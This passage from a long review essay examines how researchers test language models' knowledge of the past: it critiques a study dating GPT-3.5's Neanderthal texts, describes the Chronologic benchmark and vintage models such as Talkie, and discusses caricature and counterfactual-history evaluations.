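This method can't give a text a date later than 2013.5, however current the text is, because it averages 20 different years and the latest possible set is 2004 to 2023. A text would get that date only if it were closer to each of those years than to any earlier year.

Noise then pulls the date toward the middle of the range. If the 80 years with abstracts are spread evenly from 1923 to 2023, 20 of them picked at random will average about 1973. If a text is fully up to date, but only 10 of its 20 closest years reflect this and the other 10 are random, its estimated date would be about 1993.

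The early years can make the estimated date even earlier, because they have few abstracts. In every cluster, at least three-quarters of the abstracts are more recent than the latest date the study assigned, around 1990. An average over two or three abstracts varies much more than an average over fifty, so years with few abstracts are more likely to be among both the closest and the most distant years.

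An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 40 years, spread evenly over 1923–1983, have 2 abstracts each, and each of the 40 years from 1984 to 2023 has 50. That makes 2,080 abstracts, close to the real total. Suppose also that an abstract's distance from the generated texts has nothing to do with its date. The yearly averages will then vary five times as much in the early period. If they follow a normal distribution, about 16 of the 20 closest years will be early ones, and the expected date will be

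(16 × 1953 + 4 × 2003.5) / 20 ≈ 1963

With 6 abstracts in each early year and 46 in each later one, the estimated date would be about 1968. So a date in the 1960s can appear even when the texts contain no information about how old their ideas are. Generating more texts would not help, because the noise comes from the abstracts.

This doesn't prove that the real result is noise. With the same abstracts, the method dated DALL-E 3's images to the late 1980s and early 1990s, so it does not give everything the same date. But Magnani and Clindaniel call the date an exploratory signal, and the example shows that we can't accept the early 1960s date without more evidence.

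### What the encoder compares

CLIP is also a poor choice for comparing paragraphs because it accepts at most 77 tokens (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Long-CLIP*). The image descriptions in *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* (2023) averaged 1,111 words, or 1,279 CLIP tokens. At that rate, 77 tokens is about 67 words, and the two typical paragraphs are about twice that long.

Magnani and Clindaniel do not explain how they handled texts longer than CLIP's limit. If their software cut off the excess, which is common practice, CLIP processed only about the first half of each typical paragraph. The cutoff would have come soon after the boar hunt in the general text, and just before the toolmaking, the fire and the children in the expert one. CLIP would also have processed only the opening sentences of most abstracts of normal length.

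CLIP may not have given equal weight to all the text it read. Zhang and colleagues found that, when matching captions to images, CLIP gained little from words after the first 20 tokens. The first 20 tokens of the general text cover little more than a Neanderthal getting up at sunrise. The simplest fix is to rerun the public code with an encoder made for longer texts. Splitting each text into pieces and averaging their embeddings is another option, but *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* cites work suggesting that this would be ineffective for long descriptions.

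Genre would still be a problem with a better encoder, because the study compares popular paragraphs with scholarly abstracts. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Medium Is Not the Message* how much a text's source can affect its embedding. When they clustered senators' tweets together with summaries of bills, some clusters came mostly from one source, although both covered the same political topics. In a larger test on bill summaries, newspaper articles and executive orders, they mathematically removed source information from the embeddings, and the clusters then matched the topics better for all ten encoders. CLIP was not one of the ten, but it has no obvious protection against the same problem.

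A plain paragraph about hunting and fire may resemble abstracts from the 1960s because those abstracts use less technical language and do not mention ancient DNA. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, the paragraph would get the same early date even if all of it were consistent with current research.

### Three missing controls

The study did not test its dating method on texts of known age. Three controls would fix this, as long as they go through exactly the same steps as the generated texts.

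The most important comparison is with recent popular writing by people. A researcher could collect 100 paragraphs about Neanderthal daily life from museum websites, magazines and children's books published since 2015, each about as long as the generated ones. If the method also dates these to the early 1960s, the date reflects the genre. If it dates them to around 1995, GPT-3.5's texts do resemble older scholarship more than recent human writing does. Popular paragraphs from the 1960s would be useful too, because if the method can't tell them from recent ones, it can't date a model's paragraphs either.

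To test the method on text of the same genre as the collection, the researcher would remove 100 abstracts from 2019–2023 and estimate their date using the rest. A result near 2010 would be about as good as the method allows, while a result near 1985 would mean that the method dates even current scholarship decades too early. Repeating the test for earlier decades would show how to convert estimated dates into actual ones.

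The random baseline requires no new texts. The researcher shuffles the publication years among the abstracts, keeping the number of abstracts per year the same, and estimates the date of GPT-3.5's texts again. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of dates the method produces when the years carry no information. If the middle 95% of these dates runs from, say, 1955 to 1972, a result in the early 1960s is no evidence that the model's ideas are old.

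Without these controls, the descriptions of the paragraphs still hold, as does the finding that the expert prompt made them more like abstracts. We can also safely conclude that GPT-3.5 rarely writes anything resembling scholarship on Neanderthals when asked for one paragraph with no further guidance, although few people would expect it to. The study doesn't support the claim that the model's knowledge dates from the 1960s. The University of Maine, where Magnani works, goes further in its notice *Debrief features study on gap in generative AI*, stating that the narratives "referenced outdated research", although the typical paragraphs don't refer to any research.

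### Asking newer models directly

Newer models have long since replaced GPT-3.5, and nobody appears to have repeated the study on a current one. A related archaeological study from earlier in 2025, *The Origins and Veracity of References ‘Cited’ by Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, examines which archaeological literature ChatGPT-4o, ScholarGPT and a DeepSeek model seem to have learned from, rather than how old the ideas in their output are.

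Medical researchers have tested for outdated knowledge more directly, by asking about points on which expert advice has changed. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from successive versions of clinical guidelines. Each has a current answer, an outdated answer, two wrong answers that match neither version, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current answer 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1%, and the two wrong ones 2.9% in total. If its mistakes were random guesses, GPT-5 would have chosen the outdated answer about half as often as the two wrong ones together, but it chose the outdated answer five times as often.

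Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, show why such a control matters. They gave eight models 512 medical questions on which the conclusion of systematic reviews had changed, and the models gave the outdated answer 32% to 41% of the time. But there were only three possible answers, so random guessing would give the outdated one about 33% of the time.

Magnani and Clindaniel offer one explanation for dated text that Vladika and colleagues' study does support: older work is easier to find in training data. Vladika and colleagues searched OLMo 2's public training text for the titles of the reviews and found that the older ones appeared more often. Guan and colleagues also found that models did worse on more recent guidelines, though performance declined gradually rather than dropping suddenly at the knowledge cutoff. But the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate when asked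 for the older version of a guideline as when asked for the current one. A model can therefore be weak on the newest findings without being better at recalling old ones.

A similar test for Neanderthals could start with an open question about what materials they used for tools and equipment. Magnani and Clindaniel cite a 2020 paper that reports direct evidence of Neanderthal fibre technology. If a model mentions fibre unprompted, its picture probably includes recent research. If it leaves fibre out, the researcher can ask about it directly. A model that repeatedly answers that no such evidence exists is out of date on that point.

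## Asking for period-style text and judging how well it fits the period

Dating the ideas in a text, as Magnani and Clindaniel tried to do, is hard. Dating its prose is easier, because researchers can train a classifier on books with known publication years and then test it on other books. In 2025, Underwood and colleagues used such a classifier to test whether a modern model could write in the style of an earlier period on request, and found that it mostly couldn't. Current models can nearly match a period's wording, but they still often write things that the person they are imitating would not have written.

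### Continuing a book from 1913

The classifier was a version of RoBERTa, a small language model, trained on American writing from 1810 to 2009 to predict when a text was written. The researchers gave GPT-4o paragraphs from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the year of each, and had it continue them in the same style. One paragraph from 1913 describes early film projection and ends with the use of cold light in photography. GPT-4o's continuation describes how cold light "revolutionized the approach to capturing images" and mentions "wildlife and candid human photography".

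Because the classifier gives every text a date, each set of texts has a distribution of dates. The researchers compared these distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

KL(P ‖ M) is the average of log(P/M) over dates drawn from P. It is 0 when P and M are identical and grows as P moves away from M.

| Source of the continuations | Divergence from real passages |
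|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one example passage | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, 20 example passages | 0.350 |
| GPT-1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.002 |

Twenty examples worked no better than one, and the dates for GPT-4o's texts peaked in the 21st century. The researchers trained GPT-1914, a small vintage model, only on books from 1880 to 1914. Fine-tuning means giving an existing model extra training, here on about 2,000 passages from 1905–1914 and their continuations.

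By this measure, the fine-tuned model's text fits the period as well as GPT-1914's, although the fine-tuned model was trained mostly on modern text. But the classifier was trained only to predict dates and probably relies on coarse features of style, so it could still assign a text full of later ideas to the period.

### Asking expert readers

To test the content as well, Underwood and colleagues chose 250 passages from the same decade on subjects that people now understand differently. One is an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, which then belonged to Germany. Another is about beri-beri, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus rather than poor nutrition. A 1913 description of sunrise on the moon is full of colour, because nobody had yet seen photographs of an airless world. The researchers wrote a question for each passage and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 passages at a time,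 so that no model had to answer a question from its own training data.

Three experts then judged whether each answer was plausible for a writer in 1914. They accepted 48.3% of GPT-4o-mini's answers, 64.2% of GPT-4o's and 80.0% of the fine-tuned models'. The raters agreed 79.4% of the time, but two people accepting answers at random would agree 56% of the time if each accepted about two-thirds of them, as the raters did overall. Cohen's kappa, which, like Gwet's AC1, corrects for chance agreement, was 0.554. The raters found the task difficult and often had to look things up. They also had to decide how ethnocentric an answer should be to sound right for 1914.

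The 80% is hard to interpret because nobody rated real passages in the same way, and experts sometimes reject those too. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) showed two literary scholars ten genuine Victorian excerpts mixed with ten from a vintage model. The scholars mistook the genuine excerpts for machine text 45% of the time. One rejected a Dickens excerpt because he thought "brick-and-mortar" was a phrase from the 1990s. The 45% is very rough, since it comes from two readers and ten excerpts, but it suggests that even real prose would have scored well below 100% with the experts in the 2025 study.

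A side-by-side comparison gave a clearer result. Underwood and colleagues showed new experts four unlabelled answers to each question, one real and three from models, and asked them to pick the real one. They picked it 83 times out of 149 (56%). They chose the fine-tuned model's answer 45 times (30%), GPT-4o's 15 times (10%) and GPT-4o-mini's 6 times (4%). If all four had been equally convincing, each would have been chosen about 25% of the time. The fine-tuned model beat 25% only because the other two models' answers were easy to rule out. When the experts chose either the real answer or the fine-tuned model's, they chose the real one 65% of the time.

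So expert readers could detect a difference where the classifier found almost none. This counts against relying on automated scores alone, although *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts* (2025) calls them a reliable alternative to human assessment for imitations of Dickens, Austen and other novelists. Automated scores may work for an author's sentence patterns but miss an idea that nobody had in 1914. The readers' findings also suggest that fine-tuning does not fully replace training on period text. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2026) likewise reports that models trained from scratch on historical text follow the divisions between periods more closely than fine-tuned ones.

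### A question about Macaulay

For *Chronologic*, a benchmark from September 2026, Underwood and colleagues wrote 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. They picked most of the texts at random from a large collection of scanned books and excluded well-known authors, whose words a model might have memorised. They then added books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and books published in cities such as Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. To check for memorisation, they removed 60 obscure names from passages and had four models fill the gaps, and none of the 240 answers was correct.

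Each question has a stated context, because a request for a "Victorian" view tends to produce stilted remarks about propriety. One question is how central Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India. Macaulay was a British official who wrote a famous 1835 memorandum, or "Minute", in favour of teaching in English. The stated context is a 1922 history of education under the East India Company by Baman Das Basu, a physician, nationalist and historian. The best answer is the one closest to what Basu would have written.

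The real answer comes from Basu's book. It credits Indians themselves, who founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his Minute. The benchmark also includes rival answers that are wrong in different ways. One is a passage from an 1882 report by a colonial government commission, according to which Macaulay's advocacy "turned the scale" in favour of English education. The passage is genuine period prose about the same events, and its facts may be correct, but its framing is wrong here because it credits a British official. A model that wrote something similar would have missed whose account the question asks for.

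In about 41% of the questions, the model has to fill a gap in a passage, and in 32% it has to write a new passage or a line of dialogue. The remaining 27% test knowledge and reasoning, and some of these are trick questions. One gives a 1924 radio textbook as context and asks about the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna. The correct response is "insufficient information", because that antenna did not exist until the 1940s.

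### Scoring the style

Small differences in wording can change the meaning. In an 1888 medical textbook, the ventricular stroke is "the real cause of the flow" of blood. In a modern model's version, the heart's contraction and relaxation are "the primary driver of blood flow". Every word in the modern version existed in 1888, but "primary driver" was rare before 1960. The phrase also allows for other causes, while "real cause" suggests that there is only one.

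Readers can't be expected to notice all such differences, so Underwood and colleagues trained two classifiers to measure them. One estimates when someone wrote a passage. Its typical error on real passages is 16.7 years, so they don't take its estimates at face value. Instead, they compare each answer with real passages of similar length from within ten years of the target date, and they record where the answer's error ranks among theirs. If a model's answers were just like real prose, these ranks would be spread evenly from the lowest to the highest. The score for date fidelity is

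100 × (1 − max(0, W − W₀) / (0.5 − W₀))

W is the distance between the model's ranks and an even spread, and W₀ is the distance that sets of real passages show by chance. If every answer sounded more modern than all the real passages it was compared with, W would be 0.5 and the score 0. A model can also lose points if its answers vary less than real passages do. If all its answers ranked exactly in the middle, W would be 0.25 and the score about 50.

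The other classifier estimates whether a passage is human writing from the period or a language model's imitation, and it was right on 88% of new passages. The researchers turn its estimates into a score for human authenticity in the same way. They advise against giving this score much weight because fine-tuning seems to raise it easily.

### Scoring the substance

Style scores can't measure whether Basu would have agreed with an answer, so Underwood and colleagues use model judges from Anthropic's Claude family. On 520 of the questions, a judge compares the model's answer with the real one, both unlabeled, and the model passes if its answer is at least as good. In tests with answers known to be right or wrong, the judge made mistakes less than 5% of the time.

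The other 346 questions, including all the writing tasks, have no simple right answer. Here the judge compares the model's answer with every real and rival answer to that question, in both orders, and chooses which fits the context better each time. A Bradley-Terry model then turns the wins and losses into strengths, much as chess ratings do. It gives an answer i with strength θᵢ this chance of beating an answer j:

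P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Two equally strong answers each win half the time. An answer that is stronger by 1 should win 73% of the time, and one that is stronger by 3 should win 95% of the time. The final step converts strength into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bΔ)))

Δ is the answer's strength minus the average strength of the real answers. The researchers estimate b from the data and set a so that an answer as strong as the average real one scores 0.90.

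One question, based on an American military engineer's 1861 notes on coastal defence, is whether new rifled guns will replace all smooth-bore guns. The two real answers have strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, which average about 2.87. GPT-4o's answer beat two genuine nineteenth-century texts from the wrong setting, one that uses British terms and one about attacking earthworks, but lost to two answers written by newer models. Its strength was −1.65, about 4.5 below the real answers' average (Δ ≈ −4.5), and it scored 16 out of 100.

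GPT-4o wrote that both kinds of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". The judge does not give reasons, but Underwood and colleagues think GPT-4o probably lost the comparisons because of this phrase, since nobody in 1861 could be sure that rifled guns would win. The answer mentions no later event, and the only sign of hindsight is its confidence that rifled guns would improve and replace the other kind.

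### How the models did

The table gives some of the results for freely written answers. The "years off" column shows how many years after the target date the classifier placed the answers, on average. A minus sign means it placed them before that date.

| Model | Gap filling | Writing | Knowledge | Date fidelity | Years off | Human authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, base | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 54.4 | 30.2 | 32.6 |
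| Talkie-1930, assistant | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 79.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 2.9 | 88.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 6.6 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 | −1.9 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong contexts | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | 91.0 | −3.9 | 26.9 |
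| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 6.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 4.0 | 23.7 |

Prompting can now produce period style, contrary to a 2025 finding. GPT-4o's prose sounds 79 years too modern, but GPT-6 Astra's is within about four years of the target and scores 99.3 for date fidelity. However, Astra scores only 23.7 for human authenticity, so its prose still reads like a language model's. Modern assistant training can't fully explain such low scores, because the base version of Talkie, which learned only from text up to 1930 and had no post-training, scores just 32.6.

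A good style score can be misleading on its own. After fine-tuning on 340 examples, GPT-4.1's authenticity score rose from 11.9 to 88.4, but its gap-filling score fell from 65.6 to 38.9, a decline that a check of style alone would have missed.

For writing, the best model scores 71.7, while real answers average 90. The size of this gap depends partly on the researchers' decision to adjust the scores so that real answers average 90. Without that adjustment, real answers would have averaged between 33 and 65, and the models would have scored lower too. The ranking is more informative than the size of the gap. Comparisons with human readers suggest that when two models' scores differ by 10 points, readers prefer the higher-scoring model's answer about 55% of the time, and that differences under 11 points could be chance. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are therefore effectively tied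 at writing, and all four are clearly better than GPT-4.1.

To find out whether models use the stated context, Underwood and colleagues shuffled the contexts among the questions and tested GPT-5.4 again. Its scores fell by 6 points for gap filling, 7 for knowledge and 14 for writing, so the context does guide the model, especially where the writer's perspective matters. But GPT-5.4 still kept about four-fifths of its writing score. The question itself may supply much of what the judge rewards, since an answer about Macaulay and Indian schools is on the right subject even when the context describes the wrong writer.

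### Recognising a weak answer and writing a better one

The researchers also showed the models their own answers that had scored below 50 out of 100, each next to the real answer. The models that reason before answering picked the real one 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that the models have a better sense of the period than their writing shows.

But a model could also pick the real answer because it sounds human, without judging whether it fits the period. The authenticity scores show that the models' prose is easy to tell apart from the human writing in the real answers. Repeating the test with two human passages, one of them from the wrong decade or social setting, would remove this clue. Another check is to test the models on their good answers. If they rejected those just as often, they would probably be detecting machine prose.

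One informal trial suggests that models can do more than that. Underwood and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 four sentences about sleeves. Two came from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s, one was machine-written, and one was from another period. Opus 5 identified both sentences that didn't belong. It said the machine-written one described the shape of a sleeve in detail but named no fabric, whereas a real fashion writer would have named one for readers who wanted to order the dress. It dated the other to about 1825–1835 from terms such as "pelisse" and "gros de Naples". Because a human wrote that sentence, Opus 5 could not have identified it by recognizing machine prose. This is only one example, but a larger test of the same kind would be easy to run.

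### Why Talkie-1930 leads on one test and trails on another

Likelihood scoring does not require the model to write anything. The researchers measure how probable the model finds the real answer and each rival, as an average per token so that long answers are not at a disadvantage:

L = log p(answer | question) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer. The model gets the question right if the real answer has the highest L. The table shows the percentage each model got right.

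| Model | Gap filling | Writing | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie's twin, trained on the modern web | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |

With three to seven wrong answers per question, guessing would be right roughly 12% to 25% of the time, so the unmodified Qwen models do worse than chance on gap filling and writing. Underwood and colleagues explain that these answers are long enough for style to determine their probability, so a modern model can assign a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern prose than to the right one in period prose. Talkie leads mainly because it learned to predict period prose. The other results fit this explanation. Qwen comes close to Talkie on knowledge questions, where many answers are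 only a few words long, and fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B on period text raised its gap-filling score from 8.6 to 36.2 while slightly lowering its knowledge score.

The rival answers are essential to this test. Grigorian and Yaghoobian measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text, on Victorian prose that was not in their own model's training set. Their model, trained only on text from 1800 to 1875, scored 37.59, while the modern Mistral-7B scored 16.50. The figures are hard to compare exactly because the two models split text into tokens differently, but a large modern model can evidently predict Victorian prose very well even though it also learned a great deal about later times.

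Talkie is at a disadvantage in free generation because, to fill a gap, it has to understand an instruction such as "write a clause that could stand in the marked position" and take account of the author, genre and date. The base version, which has no training in following instructions, scores 1.5 on gap-filling, and the assistant version scores only 6.3. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that post-training raised a model judge's rating of how well Talkie follows instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. On writing, the assistant version scores 32.9 and GPT-4o scores 26.0, but the difference is too small to be a reliable lead.

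Talkie also doesn't reliably match a particular decade. A cutoff of 1930 keeps out most later knowledge, but it doesn't make a model write as if it were 1930. Talkie learned from the whole period at once, with far more text from some decades than others, and nothing in its training guarantees that it can tell 1840 from 1920. Breen (2026), in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, asked it 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860.

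### What a historian can infer from each score

If a model did well on likelihood scoring, historians could use it to study norms. Underwood and colleagues suggest taking advice from a conduct book of 1910 and measuring how the probability of each statement changes with the stated date, country or genre. A rule that was standard in etiquette books might be improbable in novels of the same year, which would be a clue that manners had already changed. But no model is ready for this. Even Talkie gave the real answer the highest probability on only a quarter of the writing questions.

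A high score for free generation supports the smaller claim that the model can produce at least one suitable answer. That may be enough for a classroom chatbot, but it isn't evidence of how common a view was. If GPT-6 Astra credited the Hindu College in 95 out of 100 answers to the Macaulay question, this would measure how consistently Astra imitates Basu, not what share of Indian nationalists in 1922 agreed with him. A high score for date fidelity supports even less, since it concerns only the wording.

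Poibeau (2026), in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, separates claims about texts, claims about discourse and claims about populations, and argues that historical models represent the structure of surviving archives rather than past minds. On the Macaulay question, for example, a model's answer may be a good reason to check whether other nationalist books from the 1920s credit the Hindu College, which a historian can do by reading them. But no score on this benchmark is evidence of what Indians who never published anything thought about Macaulay.

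### Caricature of the past

When recent models imitate the past, they tend to exaggerate whatever now seems strange about it. Underwood and colleagues found that dialogue generated for nineteenth-century novels often contained "thee" and "thou" where they did not belong, and that female characters could become excessively pious. They call this dialogue "Wardour Street", an old label for fake antique English. They base these observations on reading the answers and do not report how often the problems occur.

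Such mistakes are useful evidence because the user didn't ask for them. If a model keeps making women in the 1850s pray when asked only to describe a railway journey, it is treating piety as a mark of the period. But this shows how the model represents the period when it writes, which may differ from what it can recognise. Such habits could also have several sources. Later historical novels and films use archaic speech to signal the past, and Victorian novelists did the same in stories about the Middle Ages. A model asked to sound like 1850 may also overdo the features that make a text sound old.

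Caricature is measurable. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, define it as text that exaggerates the features that set a group apart. They studied present-day groups, but their method would also work for periods. For the railway example, a researcher would generate three sets of letters: one about a railway journey with no period stated, one by a woman in 1850 with no subject stated, and one by a woman in 1850 about a railway journey. If a classifier can't tell the third set from the first, there is no caricature. If it can, the researcher finds the words that best separate the first two sets and uses their embeddings to build a scale from "railway journey" to "woman in 1850". With s as a set's average position on this scale, the measure is

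exaggeration = (s(woman in 1850, railway) − s(railway)) / (s(woman in 1850) − s(railway))

A result near 0 means that the letters read like ordinary letters about a train journey, while a result near 1 means that they read like the letters with no assigned subject, with plenty about the period and almost nothing about the railway. When Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a nonbinary person's comments on computers and electronics, it wrote mostly about identity. They found caricature most often for political and marginalised groups, and for general, uncontroversial topics.

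This method compares a model only with itself, so it can't show whether the exaggerated traits are wrong for the period. Some women in 1850 did write piously about everything, and Quakers did say "thee". To find out, the researcher needs to compare the generated letters with real ones, as with the letter from 1912. The researcher could also ask for the same letter from 1850, 1890 and 1925. Real letters would probably change over those 75 years, so if the generated ones stay equally pious, the model may be treating the past as a single period.

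### Elite sources, model judges and no human baseline

People who could write and publish left most of the surviving text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) therefore warns against treating a historical model as a person drawn from a past population. Written collections contain too much from literate, well-connected groups, and archiving, scanning and training can add to the bias. Talkie's answers show this bias. When Breen asked 70 copies of it about their age, job and home, the people they described were overwhelmingly male, many lived in London, and their jobs included physician, journalist and gentleman. In the 16 billion words that Grigorian and Yaghoobian collected, male pronouns are five times as common as female ones.

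*Chronologic* has the same problem despite attempts to include other voices, because its real answers all come from written sources, mostly published ones. A model could score 90 and still be no guide to how a farm labourer talked. The questions are also spread unevenly over time, with only about a third covering the first 50 years.

Claude models assign the substance scores, so the researchers left Anthropic's models out of the main results. Six people checked the scoring on 90 pairs of answers, many chosen because they were close. They agreed with the scoring 68.9% of the time and with each other 66.7%. On these pairs, the judge is about as reliable as another reader, but readers often disagree about what fits a period. This check also can't detect mistakes that people and models share, such as accepting a stereotype of Victorian women that both learned from novels.

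Nobody has measured how well people do on the benchmark. Underwood and colleagues point out that people don't normally imitate a Theosophist of 1903 or a fashion writer of the 1870s, so they would interpret a human score cautiously. A human score would still help in interpreting the models' scores. If period specialists also scored about 70 on the writing tasks, the gap between 71.7 and 90 might reflect how hard it is for anyone to write convincingly as someone from another time. If they scored 88, the models would be missing something that a modern person can learn.

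## Asking a model to set aside what happened later

A model that writes as someone from 1903 has to leave out everything that happened afterwards. In an alternate history, events after the invented change should follow from it, so the model has to drop the parts of the real record that no longer fit and keep the rest.

### Carter's second term

In *Alternate Histories and GPT-3*, an early trial, Arbesman gave GPT-3 short summaries of alternate-history stories from Wikipedia and then a premise to develop. In one premise, Jimmy Carter wins a second term as US president in 1980. In the model's story, Iran frees its American hostages, and Carter brokers a peace between the Soviet Union and the Afghan resistance. The resistance fighters then form the Taliban, which the United States overthrows in 2001.

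That last event comes from the real record. The United States invaded Afghanistan because of the September 11 attacks, and GPT-3's text gives no reason why those attacks, or the Taliban, should still follow from a negotiated peace. Perhaps the model treats both as inevitable. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3 was trained on many sentences about the Taliban that lead to the events of 2001, so once the word "Taliban" appeared, the rest was likely to follow. The text doesn't show which explanation is right, but asking the model whether the attacks still take place, and why, would be a start.

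In another premise, aliens invade the Confederacy in 1862. In one run, the Confederacy won the Civil War with alien allies. In a second run, the aliens founded a Galactic Empire, which a Rebel Alliance later overthrew. This is the plot of *Star Wars*, and it is no help in understanding the causes of the Civil War.

Arbesman found that the scenarios had a "feel of rightness", but warned that GPT-3 might contain a warped picture of the world. The feeling is weak evidence because readers judge an alternate history by what they have read about the period, and the model learned from much of the same writing.

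### What a "what if" text can show

*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes counterfactual history as a way to bring out the causes at work in a particular situation, and treats simulation with language models as an extension of it. A writer who removes event A and has event B disappear too is assuming that B needed A, while a writer who still has B happen is assuming that it had other causes. Generated texts contain the same kind of assumptions, which a researcher can count across many samples.

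Knowledge of the real outcome can distort these counts. *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023) simulates the First World War with several copies of a language model, and replaces the real trigger with invented ones of varying severity to see whether war still breaks out. If a trivial incident leads to war, this could mean that the model gives most weight to long-term causes, such as alliances and the arms race, or that it recognises Europe in 1914 and repeats what happened next. Any study of this kind needs to separate memory from reasoning, and the researchers ran two further experiments to do so.

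Chance is another problem. If a researcher changes one fact in a prompt and generates a new story, some of the differences come from the random choice of tokens. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, offer a way around this. Sampling can be written as adding a random number g to the log probability of every candidate token v and taking the highest total:

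next token = the v with the largest log p(v | text so far) + g(v)

A researcher can generate a story by adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the model's log probability for each possible next token, then choosing the token with the highest total. This gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The researcher saves the random numbers, changes one word of the story, and generates the rest again with the same numbers. Any difference between the two versions then comes from the changed word. This requires control over the sampling step, so it suits models that researchers run themselves. With a commercial model, researchers can instead generate many texts under each premise and compare the share that contain a given outcome.

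### Plausible and wrong

Most alternate histories have no known right answer, but economists have measured the effects of some policies, and those measurements come close to one. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, the independent researcher Yanjie He (2026) collected 40 such cases and tested four models on them, with five kinds of prompt and ten repetitions, for 8,000 trials. The models were right in 79.6% of trials. They scored 98.7% on yes-or-no questions and 69.3% on questions about whether something would rise, fall or stay about the same, where guessing would give 33%.

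One of the hardest cases was a famous experiment in which day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price for extra time. The models got this right in only 39% of trials. The wrong answer, that the fine would deter lateness, is plausible, so an alternate history built on it would still read well.

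Taking the majority answer from the ten repetitions raised accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, so the models mostly gave the same wrong answer each time. He reads this as a sign of stable but mistaken causal beliefs, though an answer repeated ten times under one prompt could change under another. On the rise-or-fall questions, accuracy was 72% with a plain question, 93.1% when the model reasoned step by step, and 34.2% when the prompt cited an invented consensus that the policy had no effect. Without the invented consensus, the average would have been about 78% rather than 69.3%.

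Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, tested open-ended answers. They collected 220 questions from sites such as Quora and an alternate-history forum, 79 of them in the humanities and social sciences. One question is what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. A model judge, GPT-5.4, breaks each answer into claims and the causal links between them. The process score is the share of links that the answer states and supports. A second score measures whether the answer covers the mechanisms and limits that a good answer to the question should mention. The final score is the average of the two.

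GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.62 out of 100, and its scores for the humanities and social sciences average about 60. Among its answers that scored below 60, 49.3% had gaps in the causal chain and 14.5% drifted from the premise, as GPT-3 did when it returned to 2001. The other five models drifted in 30% to 39% of their answers below 60.

These scores measure coherence, so a high score is evidence that a model can keep to a premise and connect its steps. Wang and colleagues say that the process score does not judge whether a causal claim is true, so an answer that clearly explains how fines reduce lateness could score well even if they don't. The measured cases in He's work are better evidence of whether a model's causal assumptions are right, but they cover only policies that somebody has studied.

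### Changing one cause

A more direct check is to change one cause and see whether only its consequences change. *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (2019) introduced an earlier task of this kind. The model is given a five-sentence story and a new second sentence that contradicts the original one, and is asked to rewrite the ending with as few changes as possible. To do this well, it has to change the parts of the ending that depended on the original sentence and keep the rest.

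The same test works for facts. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give the example of Paris being in Italy, which would put the Eiffel Tower in Italy too. If New York were in Canada instead, the Eiffel Tower would still be in France. A model can fail by ignoring the premise or by applying it where it is irrelevant.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with invented causes, such as rain making deserts expand, and asked whether something else would follow, such as more cactus growth. Accuracy was 90% or higher when the premise agreed with the models' existing knowledge, but fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, when it contradicted that knowledge. Historical premises are usually less strange than these, and the strangeness may explain some of the drop, since it isn't obvious how extra rain would affect a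 cactus if rain made deserts expand.

For the Irish famine, the premise could be that potato blight never reached Ireland. The researcher would prepare three lists before generating anything:

- **Consequences:** about a million deaths, and the huge wave of emigration in the late 1840s.
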